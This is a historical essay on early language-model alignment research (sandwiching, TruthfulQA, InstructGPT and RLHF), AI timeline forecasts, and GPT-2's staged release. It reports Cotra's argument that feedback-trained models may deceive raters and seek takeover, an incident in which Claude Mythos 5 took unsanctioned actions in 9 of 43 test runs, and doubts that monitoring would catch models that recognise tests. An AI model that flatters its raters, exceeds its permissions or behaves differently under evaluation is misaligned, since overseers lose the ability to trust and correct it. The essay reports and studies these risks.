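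Cotra wanted researchers to find ways for people without medical training to get good medical advice from a language model. Doctors would stay out of the training and grade the results afterwards. She called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of the experts. It is small-scale practice for a time when models know more than everyone. She did not think Go programs would be suitable practice, even though they play far better than any person, because a computer can score a game of Go and so nobody has to work out how to supervise the program.

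Training experiments attracted alignment researchers because they provided feedback. Shah began his summary in the Alignment Newsletter with the complaint that it is hard to do good work without finding out whether it succeeded.

In the comments on Cotra's post, one reader doubted that medicine was special, since GPT-3 had probably learned more than the average person about almost anything people write about. The reader also asked whether GPT-3 represented true medical claims separately from popular mistakes. If it did, training would only have to select the true claims. If it instead held a mix of things people say, with nothing to mark which were correct, even clever supervision wouldn't help without an outside source of truth. The reader guessed that the answer was somewhere in between.

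John Wentworth had a more basic objection. He expected that training a model on human judgements would produce whatever looks good to the judges. In his fusion generator example, the user doesn't understand generators well enough to ask the right questions about the design. He therefore thought any version of the project that measured success entirely by human feedback was doomed. Sandwiching partly answers this objection, because doctors check for advice that only looks good. It can't do so for problems that no expert understands, which Wentworth cared about most, but a method that fails even when doctors can check it is not worth trying on those problems.

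Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at MIRI, commented on a draft of Cotra's post. Cotra had left open whether a single clean solution might work at every level of ability, and had suggested that practice could help people find it sooner. Yudkowsky replied that no such solution was possible, at least "not for us". MIRI (2021) recommended the exchange to its readers because it touched on some of MIRI's more important views, including the view that alignment requires a thorough understanding of how a system reasons internally. On that view, RLHF trains the wrong thing, since it rewards good answers regardless of what produced them. But MIRI had no method for gaining that understanding, and no one had got much further with GPT-2 than the logit lens.

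### Popular mistakes and a polite assistant

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, September 2021) bears on whether a model distinguishes truth from error. It contains 817 questions that some people get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A program that predicts what people write should repeat their misconceptions, and a better predictor should repeat them more accurately. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

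| Share of answers | GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging accuracy | A person with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The GPT-3 column shows the best result from all the models and prompts that Lin and colleagues tried. They counted "No comment" as true, and more than half of GPT-3's true answers were uninformative. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. EleutherAI's largest model, for example, scored 17 per cent lower than one 60 times smaller.

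Part of this trend comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tried their first batch on the largest GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, so the 437 that remained were biased against that model. But EleutherAI's models, which they had not used to filter questions, also got worse with size. They also changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions. This suggests the models were probably repeating human mistakes, not failing because of odd phrasing. Calling the larger models "less truthful" is still a little misleading, because the smallest models avoided falsehoods mainly by giving uninformative answers.

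A prompt that encouraged accuracy made GPT-3 more truthful, but it did not noticeably raise the share of answers that were both true and informative. The gain in truthfulness looks more like caution than hidden knowledge. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raised their own models' scores a lot by including examples from the test in the prompt. They concluded that this kind of falsehood was not a difficult alignment problem on its own. The models must have had some way of telling the correct answers from the popular ones, as Cotra's more hopeful scenario requires.

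Askell and colleagues were a group at Anthropic that included Amodei and several others from the GPT-3 team. They argued that alignment researchers had long had a good excuse for not attacking the whole problem directly, because they had no general-purpose AI to study, but that the excuse no longer held now that they could study language models. They called an AI aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and admitted that these aims are vague and sometimes conflict. They thought that if nobody could meet these aims even with existing models, that would be a strong argument for more caution.

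The simplest method in "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) was a prompt of 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. Anthropic researchers tried it on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, which they scored using about 200 pairs of answers the researchers had written. The prompt improved the scores, especially for larger models. The models also became better at choosing the harmless answer, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but less with it. The prompt made small models worse at programming, but the two largest improved.

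Models did best on the questions about honesty. Askell and colleagues found this a bit ironic, because the same models freely made things up in conversation. They worried that a prompt might teach a model only to sound honest. For example, an assistant that imitates helpful people might offer to book a flight even though it cannot.

Askell and colleagues had people chat with two models at a time and choose the better reply. Ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters and then hardly changed at 52 billion. The researchers blamed the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, and did not believe that the two largest models were equally good. If so, ordinary raters were already having trouble telling a better model from a worse one in 2021, when experts still knew more than the models about nearly every subject.

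### InstructGPT

OpenAI had meanwhile been applying RLHF to whatever tasks its customers requested. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from customers, and the contractors wrote others themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers is efficient because it gives 36 pairwise comparisons at once. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it, with the same penalty for drifting as before.

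This training made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax" and feared that developers would avoid any method with a high tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Because GPT-3 depends heavily on its prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a better one, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 used the best prompt they found. Most of the test prompts came from people who were already using an early InstructGPT, and the raters had also supplied the training data, so the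 prompts and the raters could both have favoured the new models. But the results were much the same with new raters, and with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3, at 21 per cent of the time against 41 per cent. On TruthfulQA it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

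InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but more when the prompt asked for toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user said even if this could cause harm, which they had told the raters to reward during training. It also still tried to answer nonsense questions, as GPT-3 had two years earlier when Lacker asked it how many bonks are in a quoit. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, then offered several theories.

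The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 per cent of what GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending on alignment was at that time more cost-effective than spending on larger models. They were also careful to say whose wishes they had aligned the model to. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, they agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI.

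### More capable or more aligned?

Some people on the forums denied that this was alignment at all. One critic wrote that "Instruct-GPT is not more aligned than GPT-3" and was only more capable at many tasks. In the critic's view, nobody had made any progress in pointing a model at human values. Most of InstructGPT's internal effort still went into producing text like its training data, with a few habits from the raters added on top. The critic also thought RLHF was dangerous, because any company could use it to remove the visible symptoms of misalignment and leave the cause alone, while rewarding models for understanding and pleasing people. (Others complained that it made AI more profitable and so sped up progress.)

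Christiano, who had worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI, disagreed. He called a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. He thought GPT-3 was not trying to do that on many inputs, while InstructGPT mostly was, to the extent that it was trying to do anything. He accepted that habits left over from text prediction could cause bad behaviour, but expected this to fade as models improved. He was more concerned that raters sometimes reward a bad answer by mistake, and that some actions do so much damage that there is no chance to correct the behaviour with further training.

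The critic was right that the fine-tuning was slight compared with the original training. Under ideal training, the formula for RLHF also only reweights the original model's probabilities. But "more capable" is a poor description of what happened. Wentworth had used "capability" to mean how well a model predicts text, and by that standard the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was far less capable than GPT-3, and it certainly knew less. People preferred it because it used what it knew to do as they asked, which is at least part of what most people mean by alignment. OpenAI described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

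However, Christiano's evidence came from ordinary requests, and the critic was worried about what a much more capable model would do when raters could not check its behaviour. Good behaviour on customers' prompts is weak evidence of that. The two agreed that it was a stretch to describe existing models as having intentions, and stopped there because they did not think they could settle the rest in a comment thread.

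Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) that if developers simply trained a powerful model with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, the likely result was an AI takeover. When raters make mistakes, a model that understands them can score higher by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. A capable enough model would learn to do this whenever it raised its score, and might eventually find that taking control would raise its score the most. The argument extends what Stiennon and colleagues had seen with summaries to a model that knows it is being scored. It depends on developers taking no further precautions, and Cotra told a reader that she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

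### How far the training can be trusted

Developers now use some later form of this training on every leading model. It has made the models much more useful, but not reliable when the stakes are high. In the AISI test that led to the attack on a software project, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

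Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because they probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly. It also argued that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic based this second claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it had deliberately trained models badly, its knowledge of its own training process, and tests of the finished models. It acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

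METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of AI models, was more convinced by the first claim than by the second. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not the reliability of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

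The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made Jurkovic and colleagues think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

An assurance based on models' limited abilities gets weaker with each new model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considered the danger that AI would speed up AI research itself. It again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

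## Forecasts and how they turned out

After GPT-2, people tried to forecast how capable the next models would be. In March 2019, a LessWrong reader guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020, with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters and about 400 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3 did appear in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, and its main collection of web text came to 570 gigabytes.

The reader graded the guesses that year and found two mistakes. OpenAI had not kept GPT-3 secret until 2021, and GPT-3 could not draw pictures or describe them. Branwen thought it was reasonable to expect OpenAI to combine text and images, but not to assume that the result would be the next GPT. He recommended forecasting outcomes, such as a model with more than 100 billion parameters, because a laboratory can reach the same outcome in many ways. In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, a picture generator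 based on a smaller version of GPT-3, so the reader had been right about where the research was heading but slightly wrong about the date and wrong about the product.

Many of the period's failed forecasts were wrong about the date and right about the direction. A forecaster can often fix an error of date by changing one number. Someone who expected the models to stop improving, as nost more or less did in 2021, needs a different account of how they work. (Even nost allowed that language models "might end up as sub-systems in an AGI one day".)

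### The overhang

In July 2020 Andy Jones warned on LessWrong that the world might be in an overhang, a state in which people could already build far more powerful AI but had not tried. "Developmental Stages of GPTs", by orthonormal, had raised the idea, and Jones worked out the costs.

GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. A model 100 times larger might cost $1 billion, or 1 per cent of the very roughly $100 billion that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and equipment. Jones thought GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value.

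Jones also thought compute could become much cheaper. The $5 million estimate for GPT-3's compute assumed chips that cost $10,000 each and did 30 trillion operations a second. A petaflop/s takes 33 of them, and spreading their price over a year gives about $900 a day, which Jones rounded to $1,000. A $1,000 gaming card could in principle do 125 trillion operations a second, which would lower the price of a petaflop/s to about $25 a day. At that price GPT-3's compute would have cost less than $100,000. Jones strongly suspected that other bottlenecks made this unattainable, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

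He also considered other obstacles to a model 1,000 times larger. It would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, which the world's 130 million books could supply. It would cost about $2 to write a page, still cheap compared with a human writer. He was less sure about connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500, and he thought several companies scaling up at once might buy every suitable chip on the market. He still concluded that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

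Nine months later nobody had announced anything close, and a reader asked Jones whether he had changed his mind. Jones called his post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He had assumed that his alarm at GPT-3 was fairly typical, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed in the overhang, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought, and he was "not unhappy about this".

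Jones now thought there was a substantial chance that a model only ten times larger than GPT-3 would appear within 18 months. That was nearly right, since Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, used about eight times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 70 times GPT-3's compute, by outside estimates. The project Jones had expected within months took almost three years, and OpenAI completed it before Google or Facebook. His cost calculations were sound, but companies can leave a profitable project alone for years if their leaders don't believe in it.

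Branwen had said something similar in the comments in 2020, when a reader asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, had not already trained such a model in secret. He answered that Google's researchers did not share the belief in the scaling hypothesis that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei held at OpenAI. He thought Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI laboratories, was too focused on the short term and would build a huge model mainly if it could soon use it in something like Google Translate. He thought DeepMind, the other laboratory, was committed to its piecemeal approach. Another reader suggested that Google saw no large market for GPT-3.

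Two years later Branwen reported that both laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. He now thought their main problem was organisational, because they seemed unable to release products and their researchers kept leaving for start-ups. He was judging from outside, but this explains the delay better than a lack of money would.

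### A date from the price of compute

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra released a draft report, usually called "Bio Anchors", with the period's most detailed forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI meant AI with at least as large an effect as the industrial revolution. If people used it wherever it was profitable, the world economy would grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year instead of 2 or 3.

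Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the cost of training depends on the size of the model and on how long each attempt at the task takes. Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, whereas GPT-3 was, by her comparison, a little smaller than a mouse's. A million attempts at writing the next sentence of an essay cost far less than a million attempts at a whole scientific paper, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a model can do long tasks by repeating short ones. The technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the method.

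Because nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, Cotra based her estimate on several "anchors", or starting points. The largest was the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she divided 90 per cent of her probability among the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

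She then projected three trends: chips would get cheaper, better algorithms would get more out of each operation, and companies would spend more. A simplified version of the calculation is

years to wait = log(R) / log(g)

where R is how many times more effective compute is needed than GPT-3 had, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips. If R is a trillion and g is 3.6, the wait is about 22 years, which gives 2042. If g is 10.7, the wait is under 12 years, which gives 2032. Cotra's full model gave later dates than this with similar growth at the start, because she expected spending to grow more slowly after a while.

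Cotra's best guess was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median was 2090 on her conservative assumptions and 2040 on her aggressive ones, and the probability by 2036 ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the graphs on social media.

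Most parts of Cotra's forecast have held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares it with figures that John Crox compiled in 2025. Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, and she had expected about 3.6-fold. This was mainly because better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, when she had expected a gain of 30 per cent. Over six years, a 30 per cent annual gain multiplies efficiency by about 5, while tripling every year multiplies it by more than 700.

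Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a program from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly. But progress is usually slower on a task that is already easy, and classifying those images had become easy. She said she had spent the least time on this part of the model. In a critique at the time, nostalgebraist pointed to this and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". However, nostalgebraist's main objection was that the whole forecast depended on chips continuing to get cheaper, and that assumption has caused little error so far.

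Yudkowsky doubted that comparisons with brains were useful for predicting dates. He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, somebody would probably invent better ones first. He was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra did, but mostly because existing methods improved faster than she expected.

It is too early to call Cotra's headline date wrong. World economic growth is still far below 20 per cent, and one forum commenter, using her original definition, still considers a median of around 2050 reasonable. Her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress can already be checked, and it was far too low.

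Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022. She had come to think that a model able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could soon help to build systems that did everything else. Her earlier forecast had also started from a figure for computation per dollar that was nearly ten times too low. Readers noticed that her new numbers implied a 10 per cent chance by 2026 but only another 5 per cent over the next four years, and she agreed that the 2026 figure seemed a bit high.

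DeepMind's discovery that models needed more text pushed Cotra's forecast later. This puzzled one reader, because the discovery also made training more efficient. A forecast based on reaching a certain loss would have moved earlier, but Cotra had based hers on a model size chosen by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more training.

### Other people's dates

In August 2020, participants in a LessWrong thread drew curves showing how likely they thought human-level AI was in each year. They used Elicit, a forecasting tool that Cotra also used for her report, and their answers differed widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part, later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the numbers he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030.

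Another forum user thought this discredited the method, because if the same spreadsheet could produce 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with an intuition and choosing numbers to fit. That is a real danger, but people can also check each number later, which is how Crox found the error in Cotra's forecast. When he put updated figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

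| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 (as he recalled it) | artificial general intelligence | about 2030 |
| Cotra, 2022 | transformative AI | about 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | artificial general intelligence | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Crox's figures, 2025 | artificial general intelligence | 2030 |

The events differ, so the medians are only roughly comparable.

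Kokotajlo also wrote a more testable forecast, a story published in 2021 that described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly grades add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. He got 7 of 9 right for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. His accuracy fell with distance, as one would expect, and the overall score is very good for a story about specific events written more than a year before ChatGPT.

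Some people expected artificial general intelligence much sooner. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) looks back at a 2020 Facebook post whose writer predicted it would arrive in one to three years. The writer had been impressed by how often somebody found a prompt that made GPT-3 do what others had said it couldn't. These successes showed only that people were underestimating GPT-3, and gave little reason to think its abilities had no limit.

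Another forecast was that someone would train a model with a quadrillion parameters by 2023. A critic calculated that this would take about a million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost trillions of dollars. Even with generous allowances for better chips and algorithms, the critic's estimate was around $10 billion. The critic doubted that anyone would spend that much by 2023, and nobody did.

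### Extending the benchmark curves

Researchers could also forecast from GPT-3's test scores, without any comparison to brains. *Predictions for GPT-N* looked at how scores on the 63 tests in the GPT-3 paper changed across the eight model sizes, judging most of the trends by eye. The models covered only three orders of magnitude in size, and the post warned that extending the trends much further was dangerous.

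In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden made a more careful forecast of test scores, comparing them with the models' loss and averaging over groups of tests to reduce noise. He estimated that models would need at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute to get close to the best possible scores. If developers only scaled up existing methods, he thought models would probably get there with between 100,000 and a million times GPT-3's compute. He expected better methods to reduce the compute needed by perhaps a factor of ten.

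Models approached the ceiling with much less compute than Finnveden had forecast. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short description, GPT-3 scored 79 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 95 per cent, about the same as people, with only about 70 times the compute. Some test questions may have leaked into GPT-4's training text, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Finnveden was right that scores would keep rising towards the ceiling, which many people doubted in 2020, but like Cotra, he underestimated how much better methods would help.

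### Was GPT-3 a jump?

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had a long public argument about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected a fairly smooth acceleration, visible in economic figures several years before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky expected much less warning. Both thought GPT-3 was relevant to the question, and Christiano found it "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's".

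One participant supported Christiano with a graph of the best results in predicting the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The participant suggested that GPT-3 had become famous because OpenAI was good at marketing. This exasperated Branwen, who said OpenAI had posted a paper and not even tweeted about it. The participant took back the word "marketing" but not the argument about the trend.

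Branwen's main objection was that loss was the wrong thing to measure. Researchers can extend the trend to predict the loss in two years, but not the loss at which a model will start to write useful programs or be able to break into computers and copy itself onto the internet. He asked who had predicted in 2018 that few-shot learning would appear in a model somewhat larger than GPT-2, and nobody offered a name. He also thought a trend should not reassure anyone by itself, because it continues only if researchers keep making new discoveries. Go programs that used older search methods had stopped improving well below the level of human champions, and AlphaGo surpassed them only by adding neural networks.

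Yudkowsky said he found it so hard to bet with Christiano because the milestones he cared about had no known connection to the smooth trends, and he could usually describe them properly only after they had happened. Christiano replied that people extrapolated scores on useful tasks as well as loss, and that he was happy to predict jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Another participant found it a little suspicious that the things that changed smoothly were exactly the ones that were easy to measure.

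Christiano was right about the trend, but Branwen was also right that nobody could tell from it which abilities were coming. METR has since found a better measure, the time a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that time doubled a little less than twice a year. GPT-3 therefore fits a fairly smooth trend in a useful ability, as Christiano would have expected. But METR published the measure only in 2025, so nobody could have used it to settle the argument in 2021.

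Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which they gave different probabilities, whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought the result unlikely, and a single result on which their forecasts differed by a factor of two is weak evidence about their larger dispute.

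### Branwen's two-year forecast

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), written for the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper, Branwen listed what he expected by 2024. A third party evaluated the list in October 2024, and Branwen has added his own verdicts, some of them in 2025. The table uses his verdicts where he gave them, but the judgements on China, self-driving cars and model size are based on later events.

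| Forecast, May 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong |
| Models that use all their parameters on every token will stop growing at about PaLM's size | Largely right; most of the larger models since then use only some of their parameters at a time |
| Video generation will work next, and somebody will get around to music | Right |
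| The largest vision models will no longer fall for images designed to fool them | Unproven; researchers mostly moved on |
| DeepMind will extend Gato, its single model for chat, games and robots | Did not happen by 2024; Google merged its laboratories to compete with ChatGPT |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Doubtful; Waymo was selling 100,000 driverless rides a week by August 2024 |
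| China is probably "overrated" | Looks wrong by 2026, when the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, though they trail the leaders by months |
| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden advance | Right, though he offered it only as a "perhaps" |

Branwen calls the first of these his most important mistake. ChatGPT appeared six months later, and the large companies dropped their caution and rushed to compete. He doesn't feel bad about it, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a slightly better InstructGPT with a convenient web page would be. That is a fair defence, but he had also assumed that the companies' attitude would not change. Jones had made the opposite mistake in 2020, when he expected the same companies to act as soon as the economics made sense. Both men were more accurate about the technology than about how the companies' leaders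 would respond to it.

### Still too late in 2026

AI researchers outside the alignment community also often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a large survey from mid-2022, they expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do it months later.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress despite knowing about this tendency. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. She also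 doubted the measure would mean much beyond that point, because people can usually divide a month's work into smaller pieces, and teams of AI agents might be able to do the same.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists evidence for early dates, including AI companies' soaring revenue and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI, but also evidence against them, such as AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

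Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026. By early December that had not happened, though AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code. She had thought it much more likely within three to five years, but could no longer find "any solid trend" that ruled out its happening sooner.

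## Decisions to withhold, copy and build the models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it expected people to use such models to deceive others. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a version with less than a tenth of the parameters, but not the training code or the training data. According to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, AI researchers routinely share their software and expect each other to do so, and many were annoyed by OpenAI's decision.

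### The staged release of GPT-2

The announcement listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, later thought that the company had named the right misuses but hadn't done enough to support its claims about them. He wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had no experiment on, for example, impersonation.

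OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build their own GPT-2, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that AI researchers would use the time to discuss what such models might do. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each.

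| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | Main grounds for releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | no sign of malicious use, and several useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | only slightly more convincing than the previous version |

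OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 model to a few research partners before releasing it to the public. Researchers at Cornell University asked people whether news articles were credible. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72 per cent of people in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the 72 per cent figure applies to selected articles rather than to GPT-2's output in general.

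The Cornell team later gave the 355-million-parameter version of the model a credibility score of 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to publish. This makes sense, because the second-largest model was already public and the full one added little to the danger. But a laboratory that releases its models in small enough steps can use the same argument every time, however much more dangerous the last model is than the first.

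Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. But when machine-written text is rare, a detector that is right about 95 per cent of posts of either kind makes mostly false accusations. If machines wrote 1 per cent of a million posts, it would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 that people wrote, so about five out of six accusations would be false. With a detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, fewer than one in ten would be false. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working filter would need at least that accuracy.

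OpenAI published the full model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), sorted potential attackers into three tiers, from people with little skill or money to well-funded groups that often work for governments. OpenAI monitored forums on fraud, malware and disinformation to track the less skilled ones. Brown and colleagues later reported that people on these forums had often discussed misuse after GPT-2 came out, mostly when language models were in the news, but that OpenAI had since seen fewer experiments and no successful use. Government-backed groups do not usually discuss their operations in public, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts, who had noticed no difference in these groups' operations since GPT-2's release.

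This is fairly good evidence that petty criminals had not adopted GPT-2. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which could hide what they were doing and train a model without OpenAI's help. OpenAI acknowledged both problems.

### Fake text, and practice for something worse

OpenAI wanted to slow the spread of fake text. It also wanted AI researchers to get used to asking whether a result was safe to publish before anyone had one that clearly was not. Critics of the decision usually had the first aim in mind.

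Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. Training the first GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month, and he guessed that GPT-2 needed ten times as much computing. Renting ten servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour per server, would cost about $50,000 for a month, which he doubled to allow for mistakes. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and do it for about $20,000.

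Withholding the model would therefore keep it from hobbyists and small organisations, but not from a foreign government that wanted to influence an election. Howard considered that the most likely misuse. He also thought people would need the same tools to identify fake text and push back against it. But he expected nobody would have a copy for at least a couple of months, which gave everyone some time to prepare. He also did not want to encourage AI researchers to release dangerous things without warning. He ended by saying he did not know what OpenAI should do.

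The online magazine The Gradient published articles for and against releasing the full GPT-2 model. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support. A flood of fake comments had recently supported ending net neutrality in the United States, and people had spotted them because they were nearly identical. GPT-2 could write each one differently. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that restricting access makes sense only for certain types of dangerous technology and that GPT-2 was not one of them. People who favored release often mentioned Photoshop, which had made the public warier of photographs without being banned. Zelikman answered that people communicate mostly in words, so they could not learn to distrust text without giving up much of what makes the internet useful.

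Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, made Howard's point about defence more firmly. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that large language models were the best available tools for recognising their own output, so withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI had shared the full model with partners who could work on countermeasures, but there were only four.

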